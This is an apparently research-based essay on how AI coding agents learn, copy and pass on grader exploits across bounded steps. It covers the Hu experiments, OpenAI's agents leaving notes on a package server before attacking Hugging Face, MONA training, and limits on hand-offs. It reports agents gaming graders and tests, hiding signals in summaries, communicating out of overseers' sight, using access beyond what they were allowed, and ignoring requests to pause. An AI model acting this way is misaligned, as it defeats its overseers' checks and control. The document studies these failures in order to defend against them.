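A model that resists one route can be vulnerable to another. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the trick from code, but carried it out in 16% of cases when a plan included instructions to do so. Opus 4.7 readily copied the trick from code but followed few of the plans. A developer who tested only one route could misjudge which model is safer. When an untrained Qwen model wrote the plans, none of the models in the table hacked the grader in more than 1% of cases, even with repeated attempts.

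The rate also depended on the trick. With ten examples from the Gemma source, the rate for Opus 4.7 was only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test set-up, whereas a line that ends the program has no obvious connection to the problem.

The experiment made copying easy. According to each target's instructions, the examples came from its own team and had passed the automated grader, and the testing program would load any extra files before running the tests. Some targets may have included the configuration file because they took it for the team's normal practice. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 could surely have written the file and was probably unwilling to, while some of the smaller models may have been unable to use the trick.

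In one set of controls, the source had gone through reinforcement learning without reading the documents, and no target hacked. In the other, the source had read the documents but had not gone through reinforcement learning, and the highest hack rate for any target was 2.1%. So seeing another model's code was not enough by itself to make targets start cheating.

Hu and colleagues also told an ordinary Gemma model, with no special training, to use the trick and encourage others to use it. It produced about as many hacks as the trained source, and its hacks spread at a similar rate. So how an agent came to cheat may not matter much once its hack is in the code.

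Some of the resistant models became less resistant when given further attempts. In another version of the experiment, a target whose first submission failed was shown the error messages and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19.2%. These percentages exclude cases where the first submission passed, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Opus 4.7's lower rate of 17.9% leaves out most of its hacks, because those had already passed on the first attempt.

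A cap that ended each step after one submission would have prevented nearly all of GPT-5.5's hacks but very few of Opus 4.7's. Even for GPT-5.5, the cap might only delay the hacks, because a new step that received the failed code, the error messages and the same examples would be in much the same position as the step that had just ended.

Records of success can also favour an agent that cheats. Hu and colleagues gave each orchestrator the past submissions and pass records of four coding agents and asked it to choose one for each new problem. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model. An orchestrator can therefore send more work to a cheating agent without cheating itself. In a shared repository, that agent's code would then make up more of what other agents read.

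### Chains without the original source

Hu and colleagues also set up chains of six agents. The source supplied examples only to the first agent, and each later agent read passing solutions by the one before it. All six used the same model, and none had gone through the source's training.

Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks from one agent to the next across the full set of problems, but hacks often persisted on problems that the model could solve honestly no more than half the time. Ending the tests early became much more common along Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains. Agents began to place this hack inside otherwise normal code with comments justifying it, and the comments became more frequent and more persuasive as the chains went on.

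The later versions also spread more easily. Ten examples from the Gemma source led a fresh Gemini 3.1 Pro agent to hack the grader in 14.7% of its submissions, while ten from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain raised this to 83.2%. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 15.6% and 87.1%. This could have happened without any agent aiming for it, because only submissions that passed the grader moved along the chain. If agents copied some versions of the hack more readily than others, those versions would have become more common.

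### The propagation factor

Hu and colleagues give a formula for whether a rare hack will spread. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing solutions are hacks, and each new agent reads *k* of them chosen at random. The chance that it reads one hack is about *kx*. Let θ₁ be the probability that it then produces a hack itself, and let *u*₀ be the probability that it passes without a hack when none of its examples contains one. Roughly *kx*θ₁ of the new attempts will be hacks that pass and *u*₀ will be other passing solutions, so the new share of hacks is about

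*kx*θ₁ / *u*₀ = *Rx*, where *R* = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀.

A rare hack becomes more common from one agent to the next if the propagation factor, *R*, is above 1, and rarer if *R* is below 1.

If *k* = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and agents pass honestly with probability 0.4, then *R* is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, and hacks that start at 1% of passing solutions reach about 3% after five rounds. If agents instead pass honestly with probability 0.8, *R* is 0.625, and the same hacks fall to about 0.1%. Agents are equally willing to copy a hack in both cases, but in the second case there are more honest solutions alongside it.

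A cap on steps can therefore affect how an exploit spreads without changing any agent's willingness to cheat. Dividing a task into easier pieces raises *u*₀ and so lowers *R*. A cap that is too tight for the honest work has the opposite effect. In this example, cutting honest success from 0.8 to 0.4 would be enough to make the exploit spread instead of decline. A context cap can help by reducing *k*. If each agent read only two earlier solutions, *R* would be 0.5 even at the lower success rate, assuming that one hack among two examples is no more convincing than one among five.

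The formula held up reasonably well in the experiments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hack came with comments that justified it. Without such comments *R* was below 1, so the growth seems to have depended on the comments as well as on the hack.

They then added honest solutions to these chains. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading once added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks increased when no solutions were added and persisted at 36%, but died away at 53% and 69%.

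An *R* below 1 does not guarantee that hacks will disappear, because it applies only while hacks are rare and agents hardly ever see more than one. Suppose that *k* is 5, θ₁ is 0.05 and *u*₀ is 0.5, so *R* is 0.5. Suppose also that an agent who reads five hacks produces another with probability 0.9 and passes in some other way with probability 0.05. If every solution in the pool starts as a hack, about 95% of the next agent's passing solutions will also be hacks. Hacks may therefore persist in a repository that already contains many copies, even though a single copy would have disappeared.

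### A recipe or a plan

Hu and colleagues show that agents pass on recipes for exploits. Each target completed the whole hack within its own response, so the exploit was single-step however long the chain was. A recipe, unlike a plan that continues across steps, would still work if everything the earlier agent achieved were removed and only the knowledge of how it was done remained. The configuration file would still work, but in the six-action example the last two actions would accomplish nothing without the first four.

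The planning test is more of a borderline case. Targets added the configuration file when they had a plan from the source but almost never when the plan came from an untrained model, so in practice the source's plan was usually necessary. But a target that wrote the same file without any plan would also have passed, so the planner contributed an idea but no part of the exploit.

A recipe is a problem for the argument for step caps because it spreads exploits that were already short enough to fit inside a step, but it doesn't show that caps fail against long exploits. That would require a later run to build on what an earlier one had achieved, without the orchestrator telling it to. The best evidence that agents do this comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

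### Notes between OpenAI's agents

OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes during training and testing, and intended them to work alone on most tasks. Many of the sandboxes could reach the same internal server, Artifactory, which agents used to download software packages. Agents found that they could also leave things there for each other.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026), an account of a talk by OpenAI executives, traces the activity back to 7 May, two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give slightly later dates. According to the technical report, an agent accidentally left a file on the server on 8 May during a task it couldn't complete. On 12 May, an agent in another training run left the first deliberate note, asking whether anyone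 had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the server gradually became a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What agents left | Who used it | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Requests for missing files | Other agents in training | A shared message board |
| By 26 May | Information about the server | Other agents in training | Internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
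| 8 July | A request for help, on a new board | Agents in separate test runs | Joint work on cheating the test |
| 11 July | A login for Hugging Face's systems | A separate test run | A further login, for cloud storage |
| 19 July | Keys and code from earlier activity | A different model, in a separate run | Renewed administrator access to the server |

Agents left notes over a period of months, but no single conversation lasted that long. The server broke down on 4 July after heavy use by agents, and the old messages disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day. The plan to attack Hugging Face grew out of this second board and took days.

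The agents' tendency to improvise ways of communicating may have survived the rebuild, because deleting the messages did not change what the model had already learned. The agents that set up the new board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and thinks this probably made using the server as a message board more obvious to them.

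### How a plan continued across runs

In the last two rows of the table, agents passed on more than a method. On 11 July, one run obtained a login and posted it, and another used it to obtain a second login. The other run needed the login itself, not just knowledge of how the first run had obtained it. On 19 July, an agent found keys and code that earlier activity had left in storage, and used them to regain a level of access that other agents had worked for days to get. It didn't need contact with the earlier run, and it ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the attack.

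METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes a more deliberate handover. The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task and was looking for a way to get the grader to accept a false solution. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task found the board. The first agent gave it a dossier of its unfinished research and explained which obstacle remained.

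The newcomer took over much of the coordination. It reasoned that it should delegate work rather than try to handle everything itself, and it sent other agents hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Some agents joined experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the others.

The second agent received a goal, a record of what had already been tried, and the next problem to solve. Together these formed a plan, which the second agent continued with no access to the first agent's conversation beyond what the first agent chose to share. But the two runs overlapped, so the second agent could ask questions. Bounded steps that run one after another would have to put everything in the notes.

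About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. Those that did were often disorganised, interfering with each other's work and ignoring requests to pause.

Notes also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent had stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Others read the same board, decided the activity was unethical and left. A message from an earlier step can therefore affect an agent's propensity to cheat as well as its capacity, though evidently not for every agent.

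The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents did days of unnecessary work. The incident still shows that agents can divide a long exploit among separate runs.

It also provides little evidence about very short steps, because these runs were extremely long. OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than its public products allow, and found that agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This supports length caps, since an agent that stops early may never find the notes. But difficulty also mattered. In 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no model had ever found a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A cap that made more tasks impossible could give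 more agents a reason to look for the notes.

Agents limited to ten actions each might have been unable to build the message board. But reading a login on the board and trying it takes only a few actions, so even a tightly capped agent could use what a longer run had left behind.

### Carried state that nobody designed

Agents passed information to each other through a package server that nobody had intended for that purpose. OpenAI found that the first notes were often an agent's reminders to itself, or files it had written to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes and realised that they were not the only agents there. According to METR, agents could see which packages others had downloaded even before they began to leave messages, because the server did not keep its users' activity separate. A developer who listed the repository, the progress file and the memory store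 as the state the harness carried forward would have missed the package server.

The web can also preserve traces of what agents do. In Anthropic's BrowseComp runs, where Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer key, some retailers' websites saved agents' search queries as pages. A later agent that found one of these pages could learn what an earlier one had searched for, although neither Anthropic nor the retailers had intended to connect them. A search query contains much less than a dossier or a working login. An agent might infer from it that it was taking a test others had taken before, but would not get a half-finished exploit to continue.

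## Training that rewards exploits across steps

When a developer rewards every step for the final result, the agent can learn to prepare an exploit in an early step and finish it in a later one, even if it never works out the whole plan in either step. Because training has already taught it what to do in both, the agent doesn't need a note from the early step to finish the exploit.

### How training can teach both halves

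In the password-reset task, suppose the test-writing step writes thorough tests on some attempts and easy ones on others, and a later step makes an honest attempt at the feature. That code passes the thorough tests 50% of the time and the easy ones 90% of the time. If every step receives the final result as its reward, writing easy tests earns an average of 0.9 and writing thorough ones earns 0.5. Training will therefore make easy tests more common, even if the first few resulted only from carelessness.

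Now suppose the later step sometimes writes empty code, which always passes easy tests and always fails thorough ones. If a share *p* of the tests are easy, honest code earns 0.5 + 0.4*p* on average and empty code earns *p*. Empty code earns more once *p* is above about 0.83, so the agent can learn the second half of the exploit after the first by repeating what has earned more reward. If it reads the tests before it writes the code, it could learn sooner, by writing empty code only when the tests are easy.

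Longer exploits are harder to learn this way because they earn no extra reward until every part is in place. In the earlier six-action example, three independent steps completed the exploit with probability 0.001. But training may involve 10,000 attempts, including about ten completed exploits, each of which would make all three parts more likely. Suppose a completed exploit earns 1 more than honest work and an incomplete one earns the same as honest work. A step that does its part then gains an average of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at first, but 0.25 once each of the other two does its part half the time. If incomplete exploits spoil the honest work, a step may lose reward by doing its part at first, and training might never get past that stage.

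Training doesn't always teach agents combinations of steps that would earn more reward. In an inconclusive experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than its rival in half of them. They could have earned more by letting the agent with the higher value win at a low price. Under ordinary reinforcement learning they tried this, sometimes signalling a high or low value through a tiny opening bid, and their rewards jumped. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect this happened because of the training set-up, in which two agents were learning at once over long episodes.

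### Two training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step *i* to maximise the expected value of

*r*(*i*) + γ*r*(*i*+1) + γ²*r*(*i*+2) + …,

where the sum runs to the last step. Here *r*(*i*) is the reward at step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An action that earns nothing now can still score well if it leads to large rewards later.

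A myopic, or short-sighted, objective keeps only the first term, *r*(*i*), which is the same as setting γ to zero. By itself, this gives the agent no reason to do useful preparation. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", therefore adds a second term:

*r*ᴵ(*i*) + *r*ᴬ(*i*).

The instantaneous reward, *r*ᴵ, is what an action earns immediately. The approval reward, *r*ᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer might approve of password-reset tests that cover expired links and unknown email addresses, because they should help produce a working feature. The reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the feature later passes them.

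Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version between the two, which counts the rewards of the present step and the next *M* steps before it turns to approval:

*r*ᴵ(*i*) + γ*r*ᴵ(*i*+1) + … + γᴹ*r*ᴵ(*i*+*M*) + *r*ᴬ(*i*+*M*+1).

A low γ only shrinks the weight of distant rewards, whereas this version leaves them out. Rewards beyond the cut-off still have an indirect effect, because they train the agent's later actions, which affect what it earns before the cut-off. The researchers find the result hard to predict, but expect it to be less harmful than training on the whole task.

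### What the theorem says

The theorem behind MONA concerns control incentives, which an agent has over anything it could control to get more reward. To find these incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next one, and from each state to its reward. The agent has a control incentive over a state or reward if a path runs from the action, through that state or reward, to a reward that counts in training. If the agent's incentive is over a reward that itself counts in training, the path can end there.

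In ordinary reinforcement learning, the present action can affect all later rewards through the later states, so the agent has a control incentive over all of those states and rewards. MONA trains the agent only on the immediate reward and the approval, so it has a control incentive over those two and the state its action produces, but nothing later. When the agent writes tests, training gives it no reason to make the later coding step easier.

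The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading the overseer that a poor action is a good one. The proof also assumes that the approval does not depend on what happens later in the task. If it does, the diagram needs an arrow from the later states to the approval, which restores the path that MONA removed.

### Tests that got easier during training

In a Python experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA by training Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each, using the same rewards. The model wrote tests and then code to pass them. A separate copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, and this rating had a tenth of the weight of the coding reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore trained the test-writing step mostly on whether the code later passed, while MONA trained it only on the rating.

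The ordinary agent learned the exploit gradually. After 300 to 400 training updates, both agents were writing better code. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. The MONA agent included whole sentences in its tests, but the ordinary agent already tested only single words and an empty text. After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting task, it tested with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned the same value.

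The prompts instructed the model to write only code and no reasoning, so the test-writing step left no written plan. The model could have planned silently, but its tests narrowed slowly, which looks more like the result of training that strengthened each half of the exploit as it began to earn reward.

The MONA agent passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests. It tried the exploit during training but did not learn it. The ordinary agent received the same rewards for individual steps, which is strong evidence that the optimisation horizon caused the difference. Scoring each step separately is therefore not enough to prevent the exploit if the final reward is still used to train earlier steps.

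Some details of the experiment probably helped MONA. The model's reward fell by 0.002 for every character it wrote in the coding step, so 300 characters of hard-coded answers would have reduced it by 0.6. MONA alone does not prevent the single-step exploit of hard-coding answers. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have had little room to improve. They believe this subtly affected its learning.

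### Nationality in the tone of a summary

In the loan experiment, where the model summarised each application and then decided from the summary, Farquhar and colleagues made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. The model earned 1 for approving a Welsh applicant or rejecting an English one, and lost 1 otherwise. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality was therefore

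0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Over five training runs with each method, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and the MONA agent came close to it. Both learned to avoid the penalty for mentioning nationality. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed.

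The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through tone. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low if she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income if she was English. A monitor that read only one of these summaries would have found little to object to.

An analysis in the appendix tests how far the two steps had learned to work together. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the loan decisions. They then calculated

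(agent's reward − untrained copy's reward) / agent's reward.

Early in ordinary training this figure was low, so the untrained copy did nearly as well as the agent. The summaries must have worked by influencing any copy of the model that read them. Later the figure rose to about 50%. By then the decision step had learned to read its own summaries better, and they had become less useful to the untrained copy.

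The exploit thus began only in the summary step and later came to depend on training in both steps. The figure alone is not enough to detect cheating, because it was also about 50% for the MONA agent. That agent's summaries were neutral, and its decision step had learned to make better use of honest information.

### Approval that depends on the outcome

An obvious way to judge an intermediate step is to let another model finish the task and check the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. They kept MONA's one-step horizon but based the approval for each summary on the decision of a frozen model, one whose training had stopped. Because the frozen model couldn't learn, the agent couldn't develop a code with it.

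The exploit still reappeared. The agent learned to write positive or negative summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the outcome. Although the horizon was formally one step, the approval included the result of a later step.

The researchers set out a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

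| How the overseer decides on approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts whether the action will help the agent | May approve a persuasive but bad action |
| Relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee an exploit without reporting it |
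| Finishes the task itself and looks at the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses its actual rewards | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. With the prediction market, an incentive can return without anyone intending it. Traders might notice that a summary reveals nationality, expect it to earn a high reward and bet accordingly. The overseer would see only a high price and approve the summary.

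A developer can't remove the incentive for exploits across steps just by giving each bounded step its own score. If the score for the test-writing step comes from running the rest of the task and counting passed tests, training still rewards writing easy tests.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a game on a 4-by-4 grid, in which an agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. There are two boxes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The intended solution is to push in one box, but an agent that first uses a box to block the camera's view can push in both.

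Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a policy that always plays as intended, then varied the horizon, which is how many moves ahead the agent was trained to consider. With a horizon of one move, the agent did not block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew, although the approval stayed the same. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good play but too short for the exploit.

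They also changed the camera so that blocking it took two or three boxes instead of one. When the exploit needed more boxes, the agent learned it only at longer horizons. This supports the idea that longer exploits are harder to learn, but a developer will rarely know how long the shortest exploit is.

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this habit with the intended behaviour about as quickly as it taught a new agent. MONA must therefore do more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit, because this agent already used it and stopped once it was no longer rewarded.

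*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this game with approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. Two classifiers estimated the chances that a move belonged to intended or exploiting behaviour, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training | Exploited the camera | Played as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
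| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast without a new training run. The last row comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most settings only once.

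An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to exploit it. As Heath acknowledges, the absence of exploits may only show that the agent had learned very little. With much longer training, it might have learned to play as intended or found weaknesses in the classifiers. So the experiment doesn't show that MONA works with imperfect, learned approval in this game.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

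A one-step objective may not prevent multi-step exploits if another part of the training process optimizes over more steps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
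|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But if training counts only the current reward, the agent should defect, because defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward. Like writing easy tests, cooperating increases reward only at a later step.

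Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and revealed when the learner would learn to act on it with enough training. With γ set to zero, the incentive to cooperate stayed hidden under a basic learning algorithm, and the agent nearly always defected. They then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and frequent replacements, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward for each move hadn't changed.

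One cause is that the selection process can optimise for rewards further in the future than the agents' own training does. When the researchers replaced selection with another outer process that adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward, the agents still cooperated, but only if that total covered more than one round.

Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected after every round. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so current cooperation correlates with higher scores without causing them. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can be misled by the same correlation without any selection process. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only with an artificial starting point. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to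 defect.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated the agents through different copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near its original level. It had little effect in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the users' interests and the mix of users who stayed change faster.

Developers of agents with bounded steps could create such an outer process unintentionally. Suppose a developer trains each step only on approval of that step, but tries several versions of the agent and keeps the one that completes the most tasks. Selecting on the final result favours any version whose steps happen to combine into an exploit. Choosing once among five versions has a weak influence compared with thousands of training updates, but repeated selection could strengthen it.

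### Objections and costs

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020. He argued that a model trained on one step at a time may still learn to think many steps ahead, because doing so can help it choose actions that the overseer will approve of. To train a capable agent, the overseer also has to predict which actions lead to good results. If those predictions are good enough to replace the results, they may bring back the incentives that come from rewarding results directly.

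A theorem in the MONA paper gives some support to this objection. It shows that if the approval perfectly reflects the highest reward the agent could go on to earn, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. MONA can therefore match ordinary reinforcement learning in principle, but if the original reward is faulty, the optimal policy may be an exploit. In the camera game, such an approval would favour blocking the camera, because that leads to a second reward.

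Farquhar and colleagues answer that approval should reflect what the overseer considers useful, not what the faulty reward function will score highly. If the overseer can't see why an action helps, the agent gets no extra reward for taking it, even if the agent correctly predicts that it would work. Mistakes in the approval should also do less damage, since MONA gives the agent no incentive to steer towards later situations where the overseer is likely to be wrong.

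This answer works best when an overseer can recognise a good step before seeing the result. A programmer can often tell whether tests cover a feature before anyone writes the feature. It is much harder to predict which of several changes will make a complicated program run fastest, so developers would normally measure each one. Refusing to use those measurements in training would avoid some exploits but make it harder to train a good agent.

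Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts did not see its value. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Another of their theorems shows that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

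An agent trained with MONA can earn less measured reward without doing less useful work. In the loan experiment, the MONA agent gave up only the reward that came from using nationality. In the Python experiment, it produced better code.

The MONA paper (January 2025) advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. It said developers could probably detect and correct exploits before they caused catastrophic harm. It made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor is unreliable, because training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

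The case for waiting looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents relied on a form of communication that training had reinforced.

### What MONA leaves in place

MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step exploits, but not the ability to carry them out. A model may have learned how to cheat in earlier training, and a user could tell it to cheat. It may also have tendencies or goals that lead it to cheat even without a reward.

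A multi-step exploit can also come about by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first part of an exploit might earn a high reward for unrelated reasons. For example, a reviewer who likes short, tidy tests might approve of tests that are too easy. The agent could then earn the full reward for the coding step by writing empty code. It would be maximising each step's reward separately, yet the result would be the same exploit. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than exploits that training actively searches for, because long exploits that look good at every stage should be rare.

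MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, which is one good reason to combine it with step caps that keep each step small enough to evaluate.

### Run-time caps and the optimisation horizon

A step cap and a short optimisation horizon both divide a task into short pieces, but the cap limits the run, while the horizon limits which rewards count in training. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

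In the Python experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model the two-step exploit even though it had no tools and at most 4,096 tokens per response, which are tighter limits than most coding agents work under. In their camera game, the agent had 50 moves under both training methods, which was plenty of time to block the camera, but shortening the training horizon removed the exploit.

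Many developers build on a model that another company trained. Adding step caps doesn't remove habits the model has already learned. The caps may interrupt an exploit that needs one long run, but they won't necessarily stop one that is split across steps, such as writing easy tests whenever a later step will use them, because each part takes only a few actions.

If developers also train the model inside the capped steps and reward it for the final result, only exploits that work under those caps will earn reward. An exploit that needs 40 uninterrupted actions will fail under a cap of ten, so training won't reinforce it. But one that needs two actions in one step and two more in a later step can still succeed, and training will make both parts more likely. The caps therefore limit which exploits the agent can learn, but they don't remove the incentive to learn one that spans several steps.

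## Restricting what passes between steps

If an exploit can continue through files and notes, a developer can restrict those too. The developer can clear the workspace between steps, stop later steps from changing earlier work, replace notes with a short form, or give each step only the inputs it needs. Each restriction removes something an exploit could use, but legitimate work often relies on the same information.

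### Clearing the workspace

Clearing the workspace deletes everything that earlier steps wrote there, including notes, scripts and altered settings. In the six-action example, neither a mark nor the results of the earlier actions would remain for a later step. But anything stored elsewhere survives, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a package server. Habits that the model learned in training also survive.

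*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) measured how clearing an agent's workspace affects its score. The agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games with unstated rules. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% when its files persisted and 19.9% when the harness wiped them after every call. In a version where the harness kept a complete log of actions and results that the agent could search with code, it scored 41.2% with a persistent workspace and 40.7% with a cleared one.

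Replacing the agent's own files with the harness's log therefore barely reduced performance. If the agent can't edit the log, it also can't plant a separate note there. But each log entry included the agent's summary of its plan, so a later step could have read a plan for an exploit. A developer could leave out the summaries, but the record of actions would still show how far an exploit had got. The agents also kept their recent conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fresh context would reduce performance.

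### Making earlier outputs read-only

Read-only access stops a later step from changing what an earlier one produced, such as tests. Zhong and colleagues recommend that developers hide tests or make them read-only while an agent writes code.

But if the tests are already too easy, making them read-only preserves the first half of the password-reset exploit and prevents an honest agent in the coding step from fixing them. It therefore makes sense to check an output before locking it, and to give agents in later steps a way to report faults.

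### Fixed fields instead of notes

Security researchers have developed strict limits on hand-offs to deal with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide the work between two agents. The first reads untrusted text but cannot act on it. It can pass only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list to the second agent, which takes the actions.

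One of their examples is an agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers. If nothing passes from the reports to the acting agent, it has to guess what is wrong, which is hopeless in a project with thousands of files. Fixed fields can give it the file, line number and bug type without passing on any of the stranger's sentences.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) ranks fields by how much information they can hold. A yes/no field holds one bit, a list of options holds a limited number of bits, and free text has no fixed limit. Suppose an agent has to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The part of the system that chooses actions only needs to know whether there is a request, which is one bit. The system can keep the meeting details in a variable and pass them to the calendar without showing them to that part.

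With its security checks switched off, one system that hides information completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic system, which suggests that hiding information need not reduce task completion much. The system controls direct transfers of data, but an observer might still learn something from the order in which the agent uses its tools.

Fixed fields give less protection against an exploit that spans steps than against an outsider's instructions. An outsider has to explain what the agent should do, but two runs of the same model may already be capable of the same exploit, so the second needs only a signal from the first to continue it.

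Set headings alone also don't keep a note short. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested structured notes with headings such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. These notes made the next agent's first prompt about 2,800 characters longer, which is room for about 22,400 bits at eight bits per character.

### Only the inputs a step needs

A step can't misuse information it never receives. The step that writes the password-reset feature needs the specification and the relevant code, but probably not the grader's files or the test-writing agent's reasoning. Even a permitted input can reveal too much, as when the adjusted tone of a summary revealed nationality in the loan experiment. The harness could have prevented this by passing on income and expenses as numbers, which have no tone.

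Restricting what passes between steps still requires deciding what each step needs, and orchestrators sometimes get this wrong. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, examined 292 builds in which an orchestrator delegated the coding. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required detail of the input or output format but didn't pass it on. On compliance-checking tasks, those builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

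A hand-off that omits a warning could do more harm than one that lacks a set format. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how restrictions weaken as agents pass them on. A shortened hand-off can leave out part of a restriction or turn an order to stop into a caveat. A required yes/no "stop" field would avoid that problem, provided the next step has to obey it.

### What six bits can carry

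Suppose each step of the password-reset task leaves only this form for the next one.

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Part of the task | Tests, feature, documentation, review |
| Latest test results | Not run, all failed, some failed, all passed |
| Condition | On track, unfinished, blocked, needs a human |

The form has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 = 2⁶ possible combinations, so it carries six bits. That is less than one character of text at eight bits per character, so the form can't hold detailed instructions for fooling a grader.

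Six bits passed between steps can still coordinate an exploit that the agent already knows. The six-action exploit needed only two bits to mark its three stages, and any one of the fields has two. The agent could instead use all six bits to pick one of 64 known exploits.

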